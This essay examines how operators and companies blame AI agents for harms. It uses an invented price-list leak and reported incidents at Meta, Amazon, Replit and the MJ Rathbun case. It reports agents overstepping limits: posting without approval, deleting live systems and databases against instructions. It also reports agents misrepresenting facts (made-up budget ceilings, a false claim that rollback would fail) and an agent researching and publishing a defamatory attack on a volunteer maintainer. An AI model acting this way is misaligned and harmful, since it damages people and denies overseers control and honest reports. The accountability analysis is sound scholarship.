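# Blaming AI agents for information that people leaked or let slip

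## What the excuse claims and when it would be true

The autonomy excuse is the claim that an AI agent caused harm on its own and that the human behind it is not to blame. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing files, with little or no step-by-step direction. Companies let agents read internal documents and write to outsiders, so confidential information can now get out without any employee deciding to send it, and whoever has to answer for the leak can blame the agent. The excuse will sometimes be true, but it sometimes hides carelessness and could also hide a deliberate leak.

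In an invented case, a company that makes industrial pumps has an AI agent answering enquiries in its sales mailbox. One night, the unreleased autumn price list goes out from that mailbox to a buyer at a rival firm. When the directors ask what happened, the sales manager says the agent did it.

The manager is the agent's operator because she set it up, gave it access to the mailbox and the files, and can switch it off. The company she did this for is also its operator. The email was a disclosure, meaning a release of information to someone not entitled to it. A disclosure can be accidental or deliberate, so calling the email one does not establish what the manager did or intended.

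### Five explanations

At least five different explanations could lie behind her answer, and she is much more at fault in some than in others. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, ranks fault in four levels, which *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) applies to people who deploy AI systems. The most serious level is purpose, followed by knowledge. Next is recklessness, which means being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway. The lowest is negligence, which means missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The levels serve here only to grade fault, not to determine whether leaking a price list is a crime.

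The excuse is completely true if the leak was an unforeseeable malfunction. Suppose a manager locks her AI agent out of the folder of unreleased prices, then spends a day trying and failing to make it open the folder. Later, a rival's buyer asks about prices. The agent gets into the folder through a flaw in the file-sharing software that neither the manager nor the software's maker knew about, and it tells the buyer the unreleased prices. The manager has taken the care that could be expected of her, so she is not even negligent.

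Now suppose the manager gave the agent access to the whole company drive because sorting the folders would have taken an afternoon, and let it write to outsiders with nobody checking. When the buyer's question arrives, the agent attaches the file that best answers it. Nobody wanted this, but the set-up was careless and the manager was negligent. If a colleague had warned her about the drive and she ignored the warning, she was reckless.

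A loose instruction is harder to judge. The manager fears a price war and would be glad if the rival knew that her company's prices were about to rise. She writes to the agent: "Get them comfortable with where our prices are going. Use your judgement." She doesn't ask how it will do that, and she deliberately avoids checking afterwards. This is at least reckless, because her vague order is likely to cause harm that she prefers not to know about. It may be worse, because the doctrine of wilful blindness treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as having it, as Gervais and Nay explain.

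The difficulty goes away when the person gives the agent a direct instruction. Suppose the manager is trying to get a job at the rival and types, "Send the autumn list to this address." She meant to send the list, and the agent delivered it for her.

Last, the agent may not have been involved. In this case the manager, who shares the sales mailbox with the agent, sent the email herself. She may have leaked the information on purpose, or by accident if her mail program filled in the wrong address and she didn't notice. Either way, once she knows she sent the email, blaming the agent is a lie and a separate wrong from the leak.

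Agents sometimes act against their instructions, so an investigator cannot dismiss the innocent versions of the excuse out of hand. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database of more than 1,200 executives in 2025, although its user had told it not to touch live data. The agent deleted data rather than leaking it, but an agent that can override one explicit limit may well override another.

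### Cause, blame and liability

In every variant except the last, the agent did send the email, so "the agent did it" is a correct answer to what caused the disclosure. But the manager is using it to answer who is morally to blame and who is legally liable, meaning who has to pay or face a penalty.

Causing harm, being to blame for it and being liable for it are different things, even when no computer is involved. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, a book chapter on automated decisions, discusses a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and his employer has to pay for the lost lives and property. The captain caused the wreck and is to blame for it, but the employer is liable despite having done none of the drinking. If the captain had drunk because of extreme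 clinical anxiety, he would still have caused the wreck, but he would be less to blame, or not to blame at all. People often confuse responsibility with liability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes. This confusion can also hurt the employee closest to an automated system, who may take the blame for a failure she could barely control, a position known as a moral crumple zone.

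*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives three classical conditions for moral blame. The person must have helped cause the outcome, must have been able to weigh the options and decide, and must have known what mattered. Ignorance does not always excuse someone, because there are some things a person ought to know. A driver who runs a red light is responsible for the crash even if she had never heard of the rule, since drivers are expected to know it. The manager who opened up the whole drive is responsible for the same reason. The manager who tested the locked folder is not, because no reasonable amount of checking would have revealed the flaw.

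Software cannot take the blame in the manager's place. The chapter argues that holding somebody responsible means making them a fit target for anger or punishment, which is pointless with software because neither can affect it. So if the manager shifts the blame to the agent, nobody bears it.

### Plausible deniability

A person has plausible deniability when she can deny involvement and others cannot prove the denial false. Agents are well suited to providing it because an email from an agent's account looks the same whether the agent had a hidden flaw, found the information on an open drive, took a hint or followed a plain order. The directors cannot tell from the email alone which explanation is true. They would need to know what the agent had access to and what the manager had told it.

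Her denial may concern two different things, though. "I didn't know it might do that" denies that she was aware of a risk, while "I didn't tell it to" denies that she gave an order. Gervais and Nay had AI agents negotiate contracts with each other in 100 sessions, without a playbook, and the agents consistently misrepresented their positions by making up budget ceilings and pleading cost constraints that were nowhere in their objectives. Gervais and Nay argue that findings like this make the first denial less plausible, since people who deploy agents can now read about what agents do unasked. The contract talks were simulated and nothing in them leaked, so the argument applies to the price list only in a general way. But the same findings make the second denial easier to believe, because the better known it is that agents do things nobody asked for, the more likely it seems that hers did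 too.

A manager who leaked the list on purpose should therefore not expect blaming the agent to clear her. But it can reduce her blame, because she admits only to setting the agent up badly, which is less serious than leaking the list.

People can also prepare this kind of deniability in advance. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* gives the example of a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject without facing the colleagues who teach it. He hands the decision to a committee whose members he knows oppose the subject, then refers all complaints to the committee. The chapter calls this agency laundering and defines it in five steps: someone is morally responsible for something; she ensures that another person, process or thing plays a causal part in it; she credits that other party with qualities such as neutrality or reliability; this obscures her own part; and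 as a result she fails to give a proper account of what happened. The manager who gave the loose instruction fits all five if she then tells the directors that the agent is dependable and uses its own judgement. The manager who sent the email by hand is just lying, since the agent had no part in it, and the chapter would count that as an ordinary denial of responsibility. It considers laundering more insidious because colleagues direct their questions at the agent and never ask the manager for her reasons.

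### The responsibility gap

The manager in the malfunction story escapes blame because of bad luck. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) made the much broader claim that for a growing class of machines, there is often nobody we could fairly blame.

1. A person is rightly responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
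2. With an ordinary machine, control normally lies with somebody. The manual specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it takes over control from the maker. If a candle burns down a house in the usual way, the person who lit it answers for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker does.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, in response to surroundings that its maker cannot predict. No manual can lay down its behaviour beforehand, and making errors is part of how it learns.
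4. Often no human can supervise it either, because it has better information than the operator, or works too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. Society cannot reasonably give such machines up, since simpler programs cannot do what they do.

It follows that some machine actions are outside anyone's control, and that punishing the maker or operator for them would be unjust. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The maker can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory.

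The third premise holds for agents for a different reason. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) describes a set-up in which the language model behind an agent keeps no memory from one call to the next, so it does not learn on the job as the lift does. The uncertainty comes from agents filling in details that the request left open and recombining tools and services for each new task. That seems enough for Matthias's argument, because the operator still cannot predict what the agent will do.

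The main objection is that, even if all this is true, somebody chose to put an unpredictable machine to work and had control over that choice. According to an early version in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2014), if people release agents for which no human can fairly answer, it will be because people decided to trust the algorithms and do without rules that assign responsibility. The Cambridge chapter gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows she may have a seizure at the wheel, drives anyway, has one, and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at the moment of the accident, but she is responsible because she knowingly took the risk. Gervais and Nay apply similar reasoning to criminal law by looking for recklessness in the decision to deploy.

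Matthias anticipated some of this in a footnote, where he allows that the maker of the lifts might be at fault for selling them without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. His argument therefore depends heavily on his fifth premise, that we cannot do without these machines. That premise is persuasive for a vehicle on Mars, or for a program that looks for lung cancer where there is no pathologist. It is much less persuasive for a sales mailbox, because a clerk could have answered the buyer, or the manager could have approved each message with an attachment before it went out.

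The remaining dispute is about how precisely a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that foreseeing the kind of harm is enough. The owner of a self-driving car does not know when or where it will hit a cyclist, but knows that such cars can. Similarly, anyone can see that an agent with access to secret files and outgoing mail might email the files to someone. Applied strictly, this standard makes even the manager who locked and tested the folder responsible, and leaves hardly any responsibility gap. If she instead had to foresee the actual route, through a flaw unknown to the software's own maker, then the gap is real in her case. The chapter concedes that a gap may exist where consequences are truly unforeseeable. She should probably give the directors a full account of what she set up and why, and not be punished once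 she has. Neither standard excuses the manager who left the drive open.

### From blaming the computer to blaming the agent

The excuse is older than AI agents. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that as societies handed more tasks to computers, they would suffer more harms for which nobody took responsibility, sometimes because people were honestly unsure who was responsible and sometimes because they wanted to avoid blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the four barriers to accountability she identified: so many people work on a system that it is hard to find the one at fault, programmers treat bugs as inevitable, software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them, and people use the computer as a scapegoat.

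Nissenbaum argues that the scapegoating works because people stop looking once they have found one explanation for an injury, and so underestimate what humans contributed to it. The computer also often does a job that used to belong to a person in a responsible position, so the blame seems to pass to it along with the work. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which plays an active part in the death but intends nothing.

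People blamed computers, then "the algorithm", and now AI agents. During the outcry over British school grades, people complained that the algorithm had got it wrong. According to a 2021 editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, it almost certainly had not, because it did what its designers had specified with the data it had, and the designers kept their jobs.

The comparison with a bullet fits that case well, since a bullet goes where somebody points it, but it fits agents less well because an agent may pick the recipient and the attachment itself. Different parts of an agent may also belong to different owners, none of whom directly determines its behaviour. Burgess concludes that there may be no traceable causal link between a decision and any particular human, although he still assigns ultimate responsibility for an agent to its owner. The excuse is therefore more credible than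 it was in 1996, because it is more often right about what caused the leak.

Adding the word "autonomous" is harder to justify. As Medsker and Virmani point out, engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at every step, while moral philosophers after Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law. A company that blames a failure on "autonomous behaviour" makes the agent sound morally responsible, when only the engineers' sense applies. The explanation names nobody and leaves out the permissions that somebody granted to the agent.

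Agents also write fluent text, which can give the impression of a mind behind it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this impression "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Unlike a computer in 1996, an agent can apologise for a leak at length and in the first person, and the manager can forward the apology to the directors. The apology would be poor evidence, because an agent's statements can be wrong. When the user of the Replit agent asked whether he could get his database back, the agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data by hand.

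## Meta and Amazon: blaming the agent or the employee

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta gave an engineer bad advice. The engineer followed it, and for about two hours colleagues without authorization could see sensitive company and user data. The first press report blamed a rogue agent, while Meta drew attention to the engineer. A month earlier, after a report that its own agent had knocked out part of its cloud business, Amazon had blamed "user error". In both cases the harm required actions by both an agent and a human, so an account could emphasize either one without saying anything false.

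### Two hours at Meta

The Information, a technology news site, broke the story from internal messages and an incident report. With some details from The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* and Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the order of events was as follows:

1. An engineer posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum.
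2. A colleague used an in-house AI agent to analyse the question.
3. The agent posted an answer on the forum. The colleague had neither told it to post nor approved the post.
4. The engineer who had asked the question followed the advice, which was wrong.
5. This set off a chain reaction that let other engineers into systems they had no permission to use. Their access lasted almost two hours.
6. Meta declared a "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its scale for security incidents.

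Meta said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. It was still a disclosure, although the data apparently never left the company.

The Information wrote that the agent had triggered the alert by "taking action without approval". That is accurate, but the unapproved action was a forum post, which could not open a database unless somebody read it and acted on it. The Guardian emphasized that an employee had carried out the agent's advice. ITPro's headline, *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, also presents the engineer as the one who acted. The accounts agree on what happened but differ on which step they treat as the cause.

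The agent made two separate mistakes. It posted without permission, and its advice was wrong. The missing approval may not have mattered much, because an authorised post with the same advice would have done the same damage. A colleague who had to review the draft might have spotted the error, but someone who asks an agent for help with a question may not know the answer and could easily have approved the draft.

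Short retellings tend to leave out the engineer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) has an AI-written summary that attributes the exposure to a "rogue AI agent" and its inaccurate advice, without mentioning the engineer. The entry also calls the agent "Meta's OpenClaw", but The Information had described an in-house tool similar to OpenClaw, which is a separate agent program.

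Meta's own version goes to the other extreme. A spokesperson told The Verge, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, as shown by a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread, and that things would have gone differently if the engineer had known better or made other checks. Meta also told the Guardian that a human could give bad advice too. Futurism took all this as shifting the blame to human error.

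The comparison with a human adviser is partly fair. If a colleague had typed the same wrong answer, the engineer would still have been at fault for following it unchecked, but the colleague would also have had to answer for part of the harm. Software cannot do that, so the agent's share has to go to somebody else, most obviously whoever let it post unreviewed answers. Meta built the tool and gave it to its staff, so Meta is an operator along with the colleague who used it. The footer doesn't remove that responsibility, because it showed where the advice came from but not whether it was any good.

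According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), an employee told The Information that further security issues had made the incident worse. Of the five possible explanations for the autonomy excuse, careless set-up seems to fit best. Neither engineer appears to have wanted the data exposed, and it is easy to foresee that an agent will sometimes be wrong.

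### The outage at Amazon

Amazon's case was an outage in which nothing leaked. It belongs here because Amazon blamed a human when it could have blamed an agent, which is the opposite of the autonomy excuse.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the part of Amazon that rents out computing power. In mid-December 2025, its engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, change a system that customers use. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports these claims and Amazon's reply.

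Amazon answered in February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one region, and that no customer had asked about it. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which Amazon called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The company also said it was a coincidence that an AI tool was involved.

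Amazon also disputed the Financial Times' report of at least two AWS outages involving AI tools, calling the claim of a second one entirely false. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon, so the company was disputing which of its businesses was involved, not whether the event had happened.

Amazon has a good case on the December outage. An agent can delete a live system only if someone has given it the power to do so, and with narrower permissions Kiro's plan would have failed harmlessly. Restricting access also protects against faulty scripts and tired engineers, so permissions are a sensible place to look for the cause. Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user has set it up differently. If so, a person either approved the deletion or had let Kiro proceed without asking, and an approval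 record would show which. Amazon deserves some credit, too, for accepting that a human was in control instead of blaming its agent.

Amazon's weakest argument is that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error but replied that no person did. Like Meta's remark about human advice, Amazon's argument leaves out how likely a person was to do the same thing. An engineer with the same excessive permissions might have tried many less drastic repairs before wiping a system that customers were using. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To settle this, it would have to compare how often changes go wrong with and without an agent, and its public statement contains no such figures.

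"User error" also suggests that the engineer was at fault. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave them the same permissions. In both incidents, the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require. After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Companies also add safeguards after human mistakes, so The Decoder goes a little too far in finding this hard to reconcile with simple user error. But an individual engineer cannot make peer review mandatory for AWS, so the company was responsible for providing that safeguard. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If that is right, this set-up was careless too, and Amazon shares the blame with its engineer.

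### A deleted reference to AI

In March 2026 Amazon had another dispute with the Financial Times, this time over four serious incidents that hit its shopping website in one week. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the incidents listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and said someone had removed the reference before the meeting. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, credits CNBC with reporting the deletion and says that both outlets saw internal documents.

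The reference may have been deleted from the draft as a cover-up, or because somebody checked the incidents one by one and found that it was wrong. Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims. But Amazon's denial covers a few outages within about a week, whereas the deleted reference was about a pattern over several months, so both could be accurate.

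The one incident that Amazon did connect with AI closely resembles Meta's. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still maintained that the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept given the source of the advice. It blamed the outage on systems that had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". This is more generous to the engineer than the February statement, because Amazon admits that its own systems let the mistake spread.

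Accounts of what Amazon did next also conflict. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off changes made with AI, but *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied having such a rule. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shopping site, had nevertheless acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, in a note to staff that CNBC obtained and Roytburg quotes. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

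### The moral crumple zone

When a company blames an employee who was working with a machine, that employee may be a moral crumple zone. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish took the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because the nearest human takes the blame. None of her main cases involves a leak or an AI agent like those Meta and Amazon used.

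The oldest is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so the operators inferred its level from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

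The operators' decision made the accident much worse, and newspapers blamed human error. But the plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had kept the reactor running. Elish notes that the early coverage relied on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator.

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the flight computer handed control to the pilots without its usual protections. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings lost lift. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus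 already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

The official investigation listed many causes, but American news outlets focused on the pilots. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. An autopilot that does this has met its standard even when the handover ends in disaster, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned.

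Her most recent case is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo, and running Uber's software disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down shortly before the impact. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver could be charged. The driver may well have been inattentive, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that almost never needs intervention, and people are bad at that.

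Elish's crumple zone is built into the way people divide work with a machine, unlike a scapegoat, whom anyone can pick after the fact. The machine does nearly everything and the human has to step in when it fails, so any failure looks like the human's failure to step in. She doesn't think this happens with every automated system. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians escaped blame, partly because the machine gave them no sign of the overdoses and partly because the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

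Blame in the Air France case also shifted over time. In 2023 a lower court cleared Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, finding that they had been imprudent but that nothing proved their errors had caused the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). In May 2026 a Paris appeals court overturned that verdict and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" (Daily Sabah, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash*). The companies had blamed pilot error, and by then the pilots had carried most of the public blame for well over a decade. Each company received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros, and both said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

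### Whether the engineers fit

Amazon's engineer fits Elish's idea in one important respect. Amazon says Kiro "puts developers in control", because users configure what it may do and it asks permission by default. By this description, Kiro can hardly ever be at fault, since a user either approved any harmful action or failed to rule it out. The certified autopilot escapes blame in much the same way.

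But the engineer probably had more control than the people in Elish's cases. The Air France pilots had less than four and a half minutes between the sensors freezing and the crash, with alarms going off. An engineer who gives a coding agent a job can normally read its plan first and insist on approving each step. The phrase "broader permissions than expected" counts in the engineer's favour, because if the engineer did not expect them either, somebody else had left dangerous permissions in place and "user error" is unfair. Amazon's description is reasonable if the engineer knew about the permissions and let Kiro run anyway.

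At Meta, the engineer who followed the advice resembles the operators at Three Mile Island, who also did the wrong thing because they had wrong information. But the operators had no better gauge to look at, while the engineer knew that the advice came from a bot and could perhaps have asked a person. Blaming the colleague who ran the agent would have been a clearer case of a moral crumple zone, because that colleague was the human nearest to the agent but had not approved the post. Meta's public statement focused on the engineer who had acted on the advice.

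### What decides the direction of blame

Elish found that news coverage blamed the operators. In 2026 much of the coverage blamed the agents instead, and one reason may be where reporters got their information. At Three Mile Island the early story came largely from the plant's management and the authorities. The Information had Meta's internal messages, and Amazon employees spoke anonymously to the Financial Times, so the companies gave their side only in reply.

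Those employees may have had their own reasons to blame Kiro. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leadership wanted 80 percent of them to use Kiro every week and tracked how many did. Some engineers would have preferred rival tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. This doesn't make their account false, but they were no more neutral than Amazon.

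Amazon's interest is easier to see, because it sells Kiro by subscription. If Kiro tends to delete live systems, every customer has reason to worry, but one engineer's badly configured permissions need not worry anyone outside Amazon. GeekWire similarly calls stories about AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome to a company that sells such tools. But Amazon does not always blame a person. When a much larger AWS outage disrupted Snapchat and Fortnite in October 2025, it blamed a bug in its own automation software. Meta had built its agent for internal use and still pointed to the engineer. Selling an agent seems to strengthen a company's motive to defend it, but a company that has built one and wants its staff to keep using it has a motive too. Two companies are too few to prove any of this, and controlled experiments on blame are a better test.

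People sometimes take the blame themselves when it would be in their interest to blame the agent. Nolan describes how Claude Code destroyed a live website and a database holding years of course data while the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using it to update the site. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the tool had misidentified what was safe to delete. Grigorev, who later recovered the data, wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion, although the headline of Nolan's article blames the agent.

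Unlike Amazon, the sales manager whose agent sent out the price list gains if her directors blame the agent, and the company that sold it gains if they blame her. The directors should expect each to blame the other, and should give more weight to whatever either admits against their own interest, as Grigorev did about his safety checks and Treadwell did about Amazon's safeguards.

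## MJ Rathbun: an operator says the agent acted alone

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. The attack defamed the programmer but leaked no confidential information. Still, the operator's denial is an almost pure example of the autonomy excuse, and much of the evidence for and against it is public because Rathbun, unlike the agents at Meta and Amazon, worked on open websites.

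### The attack

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On February 10, Rathbun proposed replacing a few lines of its code with faster ones. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was for human contributors. In his series of blog posts about the case, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that matplotlib requires a human to take part in new code, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to practise on. Writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, regardless of who wrote the code.

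The agent's blog has a log of what it did next, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). The agent searched GitHub, the site where matplotlib's programmers work, for Shambaugh's earlier contributions. It found that he had made the same kind of improvement for a 25 percent speed-up, less than the 36 percent its own change promised, and called this hypocrisy. It then published a post accusing him of gatekeeping and linked to it under the closed proposal. The first link had the wrong address, so the agent deleted that comment and posted another. It listed "Research is weaponizable" as one of the lessons in the log.

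The post was about 1,100 words long and, according to Shambaugh, contained obvious fabrications. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its post and readers had not seen his account.

### The operator's account

In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could fix bugs in scientific software. Rathbun ran on the agent program OpenClaw, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the operator's files), and had its own accounts. This setup protected the operator's personal data but not people like Shambaugh, whom the agent could reach through GitHub and its blog. The operator had told Rathbun to schedule its own tasks and to blog often, because reading a blog was easier than answering messages.

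The operator denies instructing the agent to attack Shambaugh and denies reviewing the post before it went up. Between these denials, the operator writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Read literally, that is a confession, but the operator probably left out a "not", since the clause sits between two denials. By denying having reviewed the post, the operator also admits that nobody checked what the agent published about a named person.

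The operator says that most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long, and that when Rathbun reported a comment on one of its proposals, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent sometimes brought such matters to a human, who told it to stop asking. If Rathbun also reported the rejection and got the usual reply, the operator left the response up to the agent just before the attack. That would be close to a loose instruction, like the sales manager's "Use your judgement." But no public evidence shows that the operator hoped for an attack, and a bored person might send the same reply.

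After the attack, Rathbun told the operator that it had been received badly. The operator says their entire reply was "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize".

### Testing the account

Shambaugh examined the agent's GitHub activity and found that it had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, without a real break. It published the attack eight hours in. No person keeps that up, so software must have been producing most of the activity. *Week Two* (Rathbun, 2026), another post on the agent's blog, probably explains the regularity: the agent looked for new tasks every hour and checked its open proposals every 30 minutes. But the schedule would have looked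 the same if the operator had typed one angry message in the seventh hour. Shambaugh considers the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but says it leaves open whether the operator directed the attack.

The speed and style of the writing also make it unlikely that the operator wrote the attack by hand, but they are very little evidence of whether the operator asked for it. The agent did its research and produced two posts of about a thousand words each faster than a person could have. The posts read like AI prose and use straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and the curly apostrophes that a word processor inserts.

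The agent's standing instructions were in a file called SOUL.md, which OpenClaw uses to define an agent's personality. Rathbun's file opens by calling the agent a "scientific programming God" and includes the instructions "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". People who want an AI model to misbehave usually have to trick it past its safety training, and Shambaugh was struck that this file contains no such tricks. The file also doesn't tell the agent to attack anyone. But instructions to have strong opinions and not stand down make an attack easier to explain, because a human had just refused the agent.

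Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file also reads: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit." The agent plainly broke the first half of this rule. So when an operator produces a written instruction not to disclose secrets, it is some evidence of what the operator wanted, but it does not restrict what the agent can open or send. The sales manager who locked her agent out of the price folder did much more to prevent a leak than one who only tells the agent to be discreet.

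There is also some doubt about whether the file is genuine. The agent's blog carried a copy that matches the operator's except for a few missing lines at the end, but the operator had shown that they could post to that blog, so the two copies may have the same source. In a comment on GitHub, the agent said that the guidance about getting along with maintainers had come only after the attack, which supports the operator. But it also said that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance, and Shambaugh advises against relying on the comment.

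The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why. Someone who had ordered the attack might well do this, but so might someone who enjoyed the attention or hoped it would pass. Shambaugh thinks the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. He also argues that the attack stayed online after the agent published an apology because no operator was around to remove it. This is hard to reconcile with the operator's own statement, which describes hearing about the bad reception and answering. Whether or not the operator ordered the first attack, they knew by then what the agent was capable of, and any further attack in those six days would have resulted from their recklessness.

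The operator had also been switching between AI models from several companies. Shambaugh notes that this kept any single company from seeing everything the agent was doing, and The Decoder presents that as the purpose. The operator may also have had an ordinary reason, such as saving money. Nobody can settle whether the operator ordered the attack from one company's records alone, because an order would have reached only the model in use at that moment.

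Shambaugh asked the operator to shut Rathbun down and asked GitHub to preserve its account as a public record. The operator went further than stopping the agent required, deleting the virtual machine and the server it ran on, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable", in words quoted by Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*. The machine probably held the messages between operator and agent, and perhaps earlier versions of SOUL.md, whose history Shambaugh had publicly asked to see. Those files could have cleared the operator, so deleting them was an odd choice for an innocent person, although someone frightened by the public anger might have wanted everything gone. A tamper-evident log held by someone else would have survived the deletion.

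Shambaugh mentions profit as a possible motive for a deliberate attack. Within an hour or two of the story spreading widely, somebody created a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun, and its price rose and then collapsed. He thinks strangers were probably behind it. He also points out that there was little reason to expect the attack to attract so much attention, which makes a scheme for profit or fame less likely.

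### Shambaugh's odds

After the operator came forward, Shambaugh estimated how likely each possibility was. The estimates are his personal judgement, but he lists the evidence for each. He puts the chance that the agent acted autonomously at 75 percent, and divides that case into two scenarios without estimating them separately.

| What may have happened | Shambaugh's odds | Closest of the five explanations |
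|---|---|---|
| The operator wrote combative instructions and the agent acted on them unprompted | 75%, together with the next row | Careless set-up |
| The agent made its own instructions combative by editing them, then acted unprompted | 75%, together with the row above | Unforeseeable malfunction at best, more likely careless set-up |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | Direct instruction |
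| A human posed as an agent, or had a chatbot write the text | 5% | No agent involved |

Shambaugh gives the first scenario a 75 percent chance, but in that scenario he still attributes the attack to negligence or apathy, and calls it a predictable consequence of the instructions even if the operator did not intend it. The operator may be telling the truth about not having ordered the attack and still be at fault for it.

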